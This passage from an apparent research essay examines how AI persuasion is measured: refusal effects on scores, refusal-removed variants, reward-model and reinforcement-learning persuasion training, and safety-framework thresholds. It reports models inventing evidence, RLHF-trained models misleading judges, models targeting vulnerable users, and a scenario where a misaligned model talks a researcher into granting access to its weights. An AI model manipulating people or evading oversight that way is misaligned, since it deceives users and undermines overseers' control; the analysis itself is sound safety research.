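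The result also covers only one model from 2024 and one kind of topic. In the group's last experiment, refusals did matter for at least one of the models tested.

### Models that argue the other side

In that experiment, 1,272 people each talked with one of four newer models. All four models had their normal safety training and permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told the models to promote the participant's conspiracy theory.

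| Model | Conversations in which it did so | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points |

Google replaced Gemini 3 Pro with version 3.1 while the experiment was running, so that row mixes two models.

For the first three, refusals lower the result only slightly. If the conversations in which Gemini didn't try to persuade left belief unchanged, its effect when it complied was 16.1 ÷ 0.88, or about 18 points. If those conversations lowered belief by 14 points, as in the earlier experiment with truthful instructions, its effect when it complied was about 20 points. Claude still leads Gemini under either assumption, but by less.

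GPT-5.2's result can't be corrected in this way. In the formula for a model that may argue the other side, (1 − *r*)*d* + *rb*, the share of conversations without compliance (*r*) is 0.786 and the total is −14.0, but the effects with and without compliance (*d* and *b*) are both unknown. There are many possible answers:

- If GPT-5.2 has no skill at promoting conspiracy theories (*d* = 0), then *b* is about −18.
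- If it is as good at it as its rivals (*d* = 20), then *b* is about −23.

Both values of *b* are realistic, because the other three models lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when the researchers told them to argue against the theories. So the −14.0 could come from a model that can't promote a conspiracy theory at all or from one that is about as good at it as Grok 4. It is an excellent result for someone who wants to know what an ordinary user would get, but a developer learns almost nothing from it about how bad a theft of the weights would be.

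Refusals distorted another finding from the same experiment even more. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Across all conversations, arguing against conspiracy theories shifted what people would share 28 times as much as arguing for them. In the conversations where the models followed their instructions, the ratio was about three, so most of the apparent advantage of arguing against conspiracy theories came from models that hadn't followed them.

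How readily a company's models argue for one kind of claim doesn't predict how readily they will argue for another. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for a plainly harmful act, but its successor, released a few months later, promoted 97 percent of conspiracy theories. Refusals can also change between releases on the same subject. GPT-5.1 refused at most a fifth of conspiracy requests in the FAR.AI test, while GPT-5.2 failed to comply with nearly four fifths in this one. Some of that gap may come from the different instructions and from talking to real, undecided people, but testers would be unwise to assume that a new release will refuse as often as the last.

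### Google's tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google tested Gemini 3 Pro in a study of 610 people before releasing it in November 2025. Of these, 421 talked with a model and 189 read cards with common arguments for or against a position. Google's only elicitation was to instruct the models to persuade and give them a list of manipulative techniques they could use. It didn't retrain the models or remove their refusals for the test, and it didn't report how often they refused.

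On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only task was to help someone decide. But Google found no statistically significant difference in how effective the two models were, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was not near the company's alert threshold for manipulation.

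In their February update, Kowal and colleagues object that the test was too small to be very reassuring. On one measure, whether people switched sides, the odds more than doubled from the old model to the new one, but some error bars covered nearly the whole chart. They think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more effective at persuasion as well as more willing to attempt it.

A rough calculation supports the first part of this criticism. If Google divided the 421 people evenly between the two models, and half of them started on the opposite side of the issue, about 105 people per model could have switched. Suppose 21 did so with the older model and 35 with the newer one, which doubles the odds. An experiment of that size would fail to detect a true difference this large about four times in ten. The second part of the criticism is stronger than the data justify. A noisy estimate of an increase is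 a reason to repeat the test with more people, but only weak evidence that the new model is more persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind then ran a much larger study, with 10,101 people in nine experiments covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. They tested whether a model that manipulates less also persuades less. The study couldn't settle the dispute, because it compared Gemini 3 Pro with cards and not with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

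In two versions of each experiment, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards one of two investment funds. In the first version it was also told to use specific manipulative techniques, while in the second it was told not to deceive the participant or invent information. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique in the first version and 8.8 percent in the second.

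The outcomes differed much less:

| Subject | Told to manipulate, compared with only having a goal | Compared with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | No significant difference | Both versions did better on three of four measures |
| Finance | Better at strengthening a belief people already held, otherwise no significant difference | Both versions did better on three of four measures |
| Health | Better at getting people to switch sides | Telling the model to manipulate led more people to switch, and only giving it a goal strengthened beliefs less than the cards |

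On public policy, cutting the share of manipulative replies by about 70 percent had no detectable effect on persuasion. One possible reason is that some manipulative techniques backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged an opposing group or cast doubt on people's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear and guilt when participants were already resisting.

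This suggests that safety training could make a model noticeably less manipulative without lowering its score on a policy topic. A tester who measured only the score might wrongly conclude that the training had done nothing. The evidence is indirect because the researchers changed the model's instructions, not its training. There may also be a difference too small to detect.

Restraint may have lowered the model's score on health. Participants choosing between two fictitious food supplements found the model less knowledgeable, less engaging and more repetitive than participants in the other two subjects did. The researchers suggest that its safeguards on health topics may have made it stick closely to the facts in its instructions. If so, the model held back without refusing, even though the topic was mild.

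They offer another explanation, unrelated to the model. The cards in the health experiments carried what looked like focus-group reviews and were unusually convincing, which would make the model look worse by comparison. Rerunning the supplement experiment with a refusal-free variant of the model would help separate the two explanations. If the variant did much better against the same cards, the safeguards would be the more likely cause.

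### Newer models in simulated tests

Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, used simulated conversations to run nine published persuasion tests on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They ranked the models with every open refusal scored as zero, then ranked them again with refusals left out. Five of the seven academic studies behind these tests had not mentioned refusals.

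Most models openly refused rarely or never on most tests. But Claude Fable 5.1 refused every round of a game in which it had to trick a simulated person into saying a codeword, and nearly every round of another in which it played a con artist asking for money. It came first or second on four of the five tests of honest persuasion, but last or second to last on all three reliable tests of manipulation. Someone who saw only the manipulation scores would wrongly conclude that it was one of the least persuasive models in the group.

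Both games come from OpenAI, which reported its o1 model's results on them in 2024. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite those evaluations when they point out that developers, unlike outsiders, can test a model before its final safety training and so measure its ability alone.

Leaving out open refusals made the tests' rankings of models by persuasiveness somewhat more similar. The average correlation between two rankings rose from 0.25 to 0.34, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Nearly all of the rise came from the two games. Refusals therefore explain only part of the difference between rankings, but they matter a great deal for a few combinations of model and task.

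Open refusals were less common than other kinds on the one test where the researchers looked for both. Each model had to write paragraphs supporting false answers to factual questions. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused openly, but in 64 percent of its paragraphs it corrected the false answer instead of defending it. Counting both kinds of refusal, models declined in 12 percent (EXAONE 4.0.1, a South Korean model) to 84 percent (Claude Fable 5.1) of their paragraphs.

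When GPT-5.6 Sol supported the false answer, it convinced the simulated reader 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the median model. If corrections never convince anyone of the false answer, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 91, or 33 percent. A less persuasive model, with the median success rate, would score higher if it declined only 12 percent of the time, at 0.88 × 63, or 55 percent.

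The 91 percent may partly reflect selection, since the model might have complied mainly when the falsehood was easy to believe. The reader was also a model, GPT-4.1 mini, which may be easier or harder to fool than a person. Still, across the group, more capable models declined more often, so scores on this test fell as general ability rose. A developer who ran the test on each new release without separating out the declined paragraphs could conclude that persuasive ability was falling when it was rising.

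Yuan and colleagues place OpenAI's move from refusals to safe answers between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. That move may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol corrects falsehoods instead of refusing.

### Topics too harmful to test

Conspiracy theories are near the limit of what researchers can test on people, and Costello and colleagues followed every conversation that promoted one with a corrective conversation. After the correction, participants who had heard the retrained GPT-4o promote a theory believed it about 6 points less than at the start. Even if such a correction usually worked, it would not be acceptable to persuade a volunteer to commit mass murder.

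Safety training tends to target the same harms that ethics committees worry about, so models comply on most of the topics that researchers can test on people, and refusals there usually lower the persuasion score only slightly. There are no human data on the topics where refusals would lower it most. The reassuring comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o comes from topics that can be tested on people, so it can't show what removing refusals would do on the others.

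For harmful topics, a tester can combine two kinds of evidence. Simulated conversations with a refusal-free variant show whether the model will argue for a harmful act once its refusals are gone, as GPT-4o did 98 percent of the time. An experiment with people on a milder subject shows how well it argues in general. Nobody can check whether that second result also holds for harmful topics. People probably resist an invitation to commit a crime much more than an argument about taxes. But a terrorist group looking for recruits doesn't need to persuade the average person, and Kowal and colleagues point out that even a low success rate could do serious harm.

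The marketing firm's campaign against a defence treaty belongs with the milder subjects. Most of the models in the 2025 tests would argue either side of a controversial issue when told to, so testing the ordinary version of such a model would probably give a roughly accurate result for the firm's case. A tester could easily check this by asking the model for a few hundred arguments against treaties and counting how many it makes. GPT-5.2's behaviour with conspiracy theories is a good reason to repeat the check for every new model, and to look for replies that argue the other side as well as refusals.

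The FAR.AI test comes closest to misalignment in its category on weakening human control, which includes statements such as that the user should give the model full access to a computer system. A model that readily argues for this on request has a gap in its safety training. Kowal and colleagues caution that complying with a direct request is very different from building up a user's trust over time to avoid detection.

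## How much training adds once refusals are gone

A model without refusals will argue for whatever the tester asks, but it may not argue as well as it could. The more persuasion training would add, the more a test of the refusal-free variant underestimates how persuasive, and therefore how dangerous, the model could become. The largest body of evidence comes from a study by Hackenburg and colleagues that *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, they varied the models' size, instructions and training, and how much the models knew about each participant.

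### Imitating good arguments and picking the best one

The researchers tried two kinds of persuasion training on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B, open-weight models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. They had already trained both models to hold conversations, using 100,000 general dialogues instead of the developer's chat training, so the models probably rarely refused requests even before the persuasion training.

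One kind of training was imitation, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised the effect by only 0.26 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The other kind used a *reward model*, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the participant's view. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This added 2.32 points.

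A simple model shows what limits this method. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's drafts follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and the reward model's scores have a correlation *ρ* with their true persuasiveness. Picking the best-scoring of *k* drafts then gains, on average,

gain = *ρ* × *c*ₖ × *σ*,

where *c*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 2.51 for 100. Someone who could afford 100 drafts per reply would therefore gain about half as much again, or roughly 3.5 points instead of 2.3. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a harder search also finds more replies that the reward model wrongly scores highly. A better reward model or more varied drafts would help more. All the drafts in the experiment followed the same persuasion strategy, and the researchers think that choosing across strategies would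 work better.

The formula may also explain why leading closed models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gained less. Picking their best reply added 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts were more alike, which would make *σ* small.

| What changed | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A later version of GPT-4o, of about the same size | 3.50 |
| Picking the best reply, open-weight models | 2.32 |
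| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | 1.59 |
| Picking the best reply, closed models | 0.63 |
| Information about the participant | 0.43 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

An instruction that required no training increased persuasion about as much as the reward model did. Some other strategies, such as telling models to appeal to the participant's moral values or to listen at length before arguing, made them less persuasive than the plain instruction did.

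The top row came from OpenAI's own training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.5 points. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and nothing suggests that it was trying to make the model more persuasive. If it wasn't, ordinary development added more persuasive skill than the researchers' deliberate training did.

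To estimate the combined effect of everything they varied, the researchers used a statistical model to find the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, instructions and training. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition. Among people who had disagreed at the start, it was 26.5 points. These estimates are rough because they rest on only 500 conversations, and combinations the researchers didn't try could be much more persuasive.

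### More claims, true or false

Most of what made the models more persuasive also led them to make more factual claims per conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. With the reward model, the open-weight models made about one more claim per conversation.

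A model with web search, which agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on a sample, rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. Instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 percent. The reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while imitation training raised it by 4.9 points without making the models more persuasive.

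The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making more claims. Llama-3.1-405B was no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. That fits with the topics being ordinary political issues, which have plenty of true arguments on both sides. A conspiracy theory has fewer true arguments in its favour, which may be why telling GPT-4o to be truthful reduced its effect by a third in Costello and colleagues' experiment.

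### What a small model puts within reach

With the reward model, Llama-3.1-8B's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said fine-tuning can make even tiny models that anyone can download as persuasive as the largest proprietary ones.

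That is true of the whole system, but fine-tuning the small model itself achieved almost nothing. The gain came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A lone activist with one graphics card could run Llama-3.1-8B and get about 6 points. To reach 9, the activist would also need a reward model that judges replies well and the data to train it. The later version of GPT-4o was still nearly 3 points ahead of that.

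Getting the data is probably the main obstacle. Paying participants £12 an hour for 56,283 15-minute conversations would cost about £170,000. That is far more than the $30,000 budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' plan, but a marketing firm with a government client could afford it. The firm could also learn from its own campaign by recording which replies worked. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't share transcripts from its persuasion studies, partly because people could use transcripts marked with changes of opinion to train persuasive models.

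### Training against simulated listeners

Unlike choosing among drafts, reinforcement learning can produce arguments that the original model would never draft, because it changes the model a little after each success and lets it build on what worked. To avoid paying thousands of people, researchers usually have another model play the listener.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, to act as prosecutors in historical London trials. A larger model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. When the juror started at 10 percent, the untrained Qwen3-4B raised this by 49 points and the untrained Qwen3-8B by 37. After 100 rounds of training, both raised it by 86 points out of a possible 90.

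The prosecutors were supposed to use only the evidence provided, but with training their invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, which they had not practised. Penalising such tactics reduced them. A tester who wants an upper bound should probably leave the penalty out, since a propagandist would. The tester then has to keep a less honest model away from ordinary users.

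If people responded as the simulated juror did, training could make a refusal-free model much more persuasive, but there is reason to doubt that they would. The trained prosecutors used phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief", which might work better on a model asked to report a probability than on a person. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) names the need for realistic listeners as one of two main obstacles to this kind of training. The other is that a single result at the end of a conversation gives the model little information about which of its moves helped.

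Varying the listeners may make the learned skill more robust. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) used the same London trials, with listeners that followed several formulas for how people revise their beliefs. After 100 rounds of training, three small open-weight models were more persuasive than GPT-5-mini, a much stronger model without that training. But no people took part, so this doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to persuading people.

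### Newer models with instructions alone

By 2026, leading models given one good instruction were about as persuasive as the best combinations of 2025. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in experiments involving 6,923 people. The models had no persuasion training and were told only to use facts and evidence. In the first two experiments, they moved opinion by 13.9 points. Elite debaters, all at least semi-finalists in major international competitions, moved it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after about eight hours of coaching.

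Part of the increase over 2025 may come from the study's design. The debaters chose the ten issues they expected to argue most persuasively, and the conversations were longer, at 14 minutes. Even so, developers have little reason to treat the 2025 figure of 15.9 points as a ceiling for the next generation of models.

The models' advantage depended on writing long replies quickly. They wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the effect fell by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have reduced the effect by about 7.5 points, so extra claims probably matter less once there are already many.

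This limits the marketing firm more than a misaligned model. An account that pretends to be an ordinary citizen will look suspicious if it answers every message instantly with 300 words. To stay hidden, the firm would have to give up some of the persuasive effect measured in tests with unrestricted replies. A misaligned assistant inside a company can write long, detailed reports without surprising anyone.

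Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05 in one experiment and 0.18 in the other, neither significant). The instruction to use facts was among the best for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures.

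Training that rewards a change of opinion may therefore do little to improve a model's ability to get people to act. This matters less for the treaty campaign, because the firm wants to weaken public support. But a misaligned model trying to get access to its own weights needs somebody to grant it, and a higher score on an opinion test might be almost no evidence that the model could get someone to do so.

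### Search, tools and repeated conversations

Web search might make a model more persuasive by giving it more facts and more recent ones. No published experiment seems to have tested the same model with and without search on separate groups of participants. On familiar political issues, search may add little, because the models already make dozens of claims and participants seldom notice the false ones. In the debater study, whether participants felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Search would probably matter more against a specialist who can check the claims, or when the model needs information about a particular person or organisation.

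There is better evidence that conversation makes a model more persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, talking with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A test that only has people read a message will therefore underestimate how persuasive a chatbot is.

Researchers know less about what happens when the same person talks to a model many times. The effect of a single conversation fades, though not completely. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the debater study, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a short chat still influenced moral judgments two weeks later.

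If the effects of repeated conversations add up, the total could be considerably higher than any single conversation shows. Suppose that each conversation moves a person by *d* points and that a share *f* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect approaches

*d* + *fd* + *f*²*d* + … = *d* / (1 − *f*).

For the invented 8-point model, with monthly conversations and 40 percent surviving, this comes to 13.3 points. But a fifth conversation on the same subject may add much less than the first, because the person has already heard the best arguments or has grown tired of them. Hackenburg and colleagues call this an open question in the debater study. *Talk2AI* (2026), which collects people's conversations with the same model about one topic over four weeks, could help answer it.

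Repeated contact also changes how people see the model. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found a chatbot more competent and useful with each session. They also felt closer to it and volunteered more personal information. The study didn't test whether this made them easier to persuade. If it did, the misaligned colleague would gain more than the firm, because the firm's targets are strangers who can stop replying at any time.

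The 0.43-point gain from personalisation is good evidence about targeted political messages, but weak evidence about how much more persuasive a model would be with someone it works with. The models in that experiment knew only things like a participant's age, party and reasons for their opinion. Someone who had worked with a model for a year would have revealed far more, including whose advice they trust and what they worry about.

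### Ability lost along with the refusals

Removing refusals can also damage a model, leaving the refusal-free variant less capable than the original. Halloran (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, removed refusals from six open-weight models using two procedures. One procedure lowered scores on general tests by an average of 13.4 percent and the other by 2.2 percent. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B's score for following instructions fell from 79.9 to 30.9. The more damaging procedure also raised the share of summaries containing factual errors by an average of 41 percentage points.

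That study didn't measure persuasion. A model that can't follow instructions would probably argue less coherently and so be less persuasive. More invented facts might not lower its persuasion score, since participants rarely notice them. Neither procedure removed every refusal. Depending on the model, 10 to 71 percent of harmful requests were still refused, so a tester should measure the refusal rate of a supposedly refusal-free variant.

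Retraining doesn't always damage a model. Costello and colleagues' retrained GPT-4o was at least about as persuasive as the ordinary version. The models Halloran tested had 4 to 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may withstand retraining better.

The same concern applies to jailbreaks, which can also reduce a model's ability, a loss researchers call the *jailbreak tax*. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that the best jailbreaks reduced ability little or not at all, while others reduced it much more. Stronger models also seem to lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using multiple-choice questions about biology and other sciences. The small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its score on average, while Opus 4.6, given as much time to reason as possible, lost 7.7 percent. The paper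 advises developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

Jailbreaks may weaken persuasion more than those scores suggest, because holding a long conversation takes more than choosing an answer. In a preliminary test on a multi-step task, some of the same jailbreaks lowered the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40 percent. A tester who relies on one jailbreak could still underestimate a strong model considerably.

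Damage of this kind makes it harder to tell what persuasion training adds. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) started from a version of Llama-3.1-8B without refusals and trained it to imitate persuasive arguments. They then had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. On the study's scale, opinions changed by an average of 0.056 with a neutral text, 0.103 with the refusal-free model and 0.178 after persuasion training. Subtracting the neutral text's effect leaves 0.047 before persuasion training and 0.122 after it, about 2.6 times as much. A further stage of training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments had no detectable additional effect.

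This looks like a far larger gain from imitation than Hackenburg and colleagues found for the same size of model. One explanation is that removing refusals had made the model a poor writer, and the persuasion training partly repaired its writing. If so, the result is more a warning that crude removal of refusals can damage a model than evidence that training can make one highly persuasive. The researchers also didn't register their plan in advance, and GPT-4 did no better than the neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with larger experiments.

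### Influence learned from approval

A misaligned model may never have had persuasion training. But developers often train models to produce answers people like, and one way to make people like an answer is to persuade them that it is good.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this with real people. They trained a small model to answer questions about long passages and defend its answers, rewarding it for answers that human judges were predicted to approve. Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. They accepted 41.0 percent of the wrong answers it gave before the training and 65.1 percent of those it gave afterwards. With a reward based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers, the share rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. The model hardly became more accurate in either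 case.

The model learned to cherry-pick and invent evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone. More time would have helped the judges, and the model was small even by 2024 standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. But the time limit is realistic for the misalignment case, because a busy researcher deciding whether to approve a change may have no more than three minutes.

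Training a model on user approval can also teach it whom to influence. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran the experiment that Dassanayake and colleagues cite, in which models manipulated vulnerable simulated users to get good ratings. Llama-3-8B learned to target susceptible users even when they made up only 2 percent of all users. Adding safety examples to the training reduced the manipulation only slightly, although the model scored better on safety tests.

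Because the users were simulated, it is uncertain how often this would happen in a real product. Developers also know about the problem and can reward accuracy alongside approval. But users' ratings are no longer the only source of pressure. Wei and colleagues point out that developers now train leading models on tasks such as negotiating and running a business, where persuading others helps a model succeed. A model could learn a good deal about influencing people from such tasks, even if no one calls them persuasion training.

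### Who has the higher ceiling

A funded misuser can train a model for a specific task, measure the result on the intended audience and try again. A misaligned model has to rely on what it learned for other purposes, and seldom gets feedback on why an attempt worked. On this reasoning, the misuser's model should be able to become more persuasive, so a test that removes refusals but adds no persuasion training would understate what is possible more for misuse than for misalignment.

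However, the misuser and the misaligned AI may not start from the same model. Unless the misuser steals a leading model or can fine-tune one through its developer, they have to train an open-weight model that is some months behind. The misaligned AI may be its developer's strongest model, even one not yet released. A better starting model can outweigh deliberate persuasion training. In the 2025 experiments, a small model with a reward model reached about 9 points, while the later GPT-4o reached 11.8 without any persuasion training from the researchers.

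The importance of training for both misuse and misalignment depends on how far it could improve a model that is already among the best. Picking the best reply added only 0.63 points to the closed models of 2025. If strong models are generally that close to their limit, a misuser would gain little by training one, and a misaligned model would be almost as persuasive without the training. But that gain came only from choosing among replies the models already produced. Reinforcement learning on the reactions of real people might add much more, as it did with simulated jurors. No developer seems to have published such a test on a leading 2026 model. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, gave Gemini 3 Pro instructions but did not train it.

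The two ceilings also concern different tasks. A well-funded misuser with a recent open-weight model probably has the advantage in a short conversation with a stranger about a defence treaty, because the available training improves that kind of persuasion. The misaligned model may be better at winning a colleague's approval for a risky change, because people have spent years rewarding models for work that looks right. In the petition experiments, effects on opinions and on actions were unrelated, so an advantage on the first task does not guarantee one on the second.

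## What each threat model implies for capability thresholds

Comparing a model's persuasion score with a capability threshold means little unless the threshold specifies how hard testers should push the model. Suppose a company sets its threshold at 10 points of opinion change. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the models moved opinion by 8.34 points when told only to be persuasive and by 10.60 when told to use facts and evidence, so changing one line of instructions would put them over the threshold.

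A lower threshold can even be the laxer standard if it is applied to a less persuasive version of the model. The hypothetical model from earlier moves people by 4.8 points if a user asks once and by 8 with its refusals removed. Suppose it would move them by 10 after persuasion training. A company that tests the ordinary version against a 6-point threshold would let the model through, while a company that tests the trained version against a 9-point threshold would stop it.

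### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025 and kept it in version 3.1, from April 2026. A model meets the threshold if it can reliably and greatly change what people think and do by interacting with them in certain high-stakes settings. Severe additional harm must also be a reasonably expected result, where "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. This is consistent with the company's experiments, which use argument cards as the comparison.

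The definition contains no number, no elicitation level and no list of the high-stakes contexts. On elicitation, Google says only that its tests generally aim to give a model the tools, computing power and other aids that real systems built on it would probably have. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google says it chose areas where its experts thought severe harm least remote, and that it counted harmful outcomes, not the loss of autonomy inherent in manipulation. The report puts the results well short of the alert threshold, a warning level slightly below the main one, but doesn't give that level, so outsiders can't tell the exact margin.

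Asking about behaviour as well as beliefs is sensible, because the models that changed opinions most in the petition experiments were not the ones that got the most signatures. Read strictly, though, the definition would exclude a model that weakened support for the defence treaty without getting anyone to act, even though weaker support may be all the marketing firm wants.

Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and warns that the threshold may change substantially. Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked" levels, which trigger a proportionate response to harm that is significant but not severe. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have one and so does stealth, but manipulation does not. A model that could swing a local referendum, but nothing larger, might therefore not trigger any response under the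 manipulation threshold.

### What the misuse label decides

Google's framework has one part for misuse and another for AI research and misalignment, and the manipulation threshold appears only under misuse. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, introduced it as a threshold for abilities that "could be misused", and Google DeepMind (2026) described it in almost the same words six months later. The 2025 announcement also discusses misaligned models that might stop their operators from directing them or switching them off, but doesn't mention that they might do so through persuasion.

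Whether a threshold covers misuse or misalignment affects which results count. Google measured both efficacy and propensity in Gemini 3 Pro but relied mainly on efficacy, explicitly because the threshold concerns misuse. This is reasonable for misuse. A propagandist will ask the model to manipulate people, so it hardly matters how often it would do so unasked. That frequency matters a great deal for misalignment, and if the threshold had covered misalignment, Gemini 3 Pro's increased use of manipulative techniques, even when nobody had told it to persuade, would have been one of the more worrying results in the report. Google said only that it would keep monitoring this.

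The label also affects how well the company should protect the model's weights. Google recommends security Level 2+ at the manipulation threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, describes this as a welcome increase from Level 2 in earlier versions of the framework. Google says it didn't go higher because harm from manipulation develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

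Both reasons apply to the treaty campaign, because journalists have weeks to expose the fake accounts and the treaty's supporters can answer the arguments. They don't apply when a model talks a researcher into giving it access to its own weights, because the harm could follow within hours, before the public could respond. Some Level 2+ measures also fit this case badly. Background and identity checks are meant to catch dishonest employees, but the researcher would be an honest one whom the model had convinced.

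A more useful measure is to stop any single person from reaching the weights alone. Level 3, which Google recommends for a model that has greatly accelerated AI development, may include such controls. If a model has a 10 percent chance of convincing each of two people and needs both, its chance of success falls to 1 percent, provided they judge independently. They may not judge independently if both ask the same model for advice.

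### Stealth without persuasion

In the misalignment part of the framework, Google tracks *stealth*, the ability to get round basic oversight, and *situational awareness*, the ability to discover and use relevant details of the setting in which the model runs. A model reaches the tracked level when Google can't rule out that, without further safeguards, it would significantly undermine human control. In one stealth test Google used on Gemini 3 Pro, the model works in customer support and can close more tickets by breaking the rules, but has to work out how a checker catches violations. In one situational awareness test, it has to notice that its settings limit the length of its answers and change those settings. Neither test requires the model to persuade anyone.

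In its threat analysis, Google argues that a model would need basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans to do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. If so, a model without such stealth is unlikely to do such harm, however persuasive it is. Gemini 3 Pro passed one of four stealth tests and three of eleven situational awareness tests, so by this reasoning it didn't need a misalignment threshold for persuasion.

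The argument is weaker for persuasion than for code. A hidden flaw in a program is plainly wrong once found, but slanted advice can look honest even to a careful reader, so a persuasive model may need less stealth than a saboteur. The argument also covers fewer models than it did. In the report on its newer model, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it cannot rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the stealth level. The same passage names the levels for hacking and biological weapons, but not the one for manipulation. Once a model might be able to avoid detection, it becomes important to know what it could talk people into if nobody caught it, and the framework has no threshold for that.

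The independent analysis of version 3.1 calls the stealth definition notably vague and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level. A study of whether a model can persuade experienced colleagues would make the definition more concrete. The framework allows for such a study, since Google's assessments at that level may consider a model's abilities, its propensities and the company's defences against it. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) comes closer to connecting persuasion with misalignment, because it links manipulating people to a scenario in which an AI goes rogue.

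### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In the original version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside the framework, through its Model Spec (which describes how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

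The criteria in the April 2025 text suggest why persuasion no longer fitted. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets all five:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
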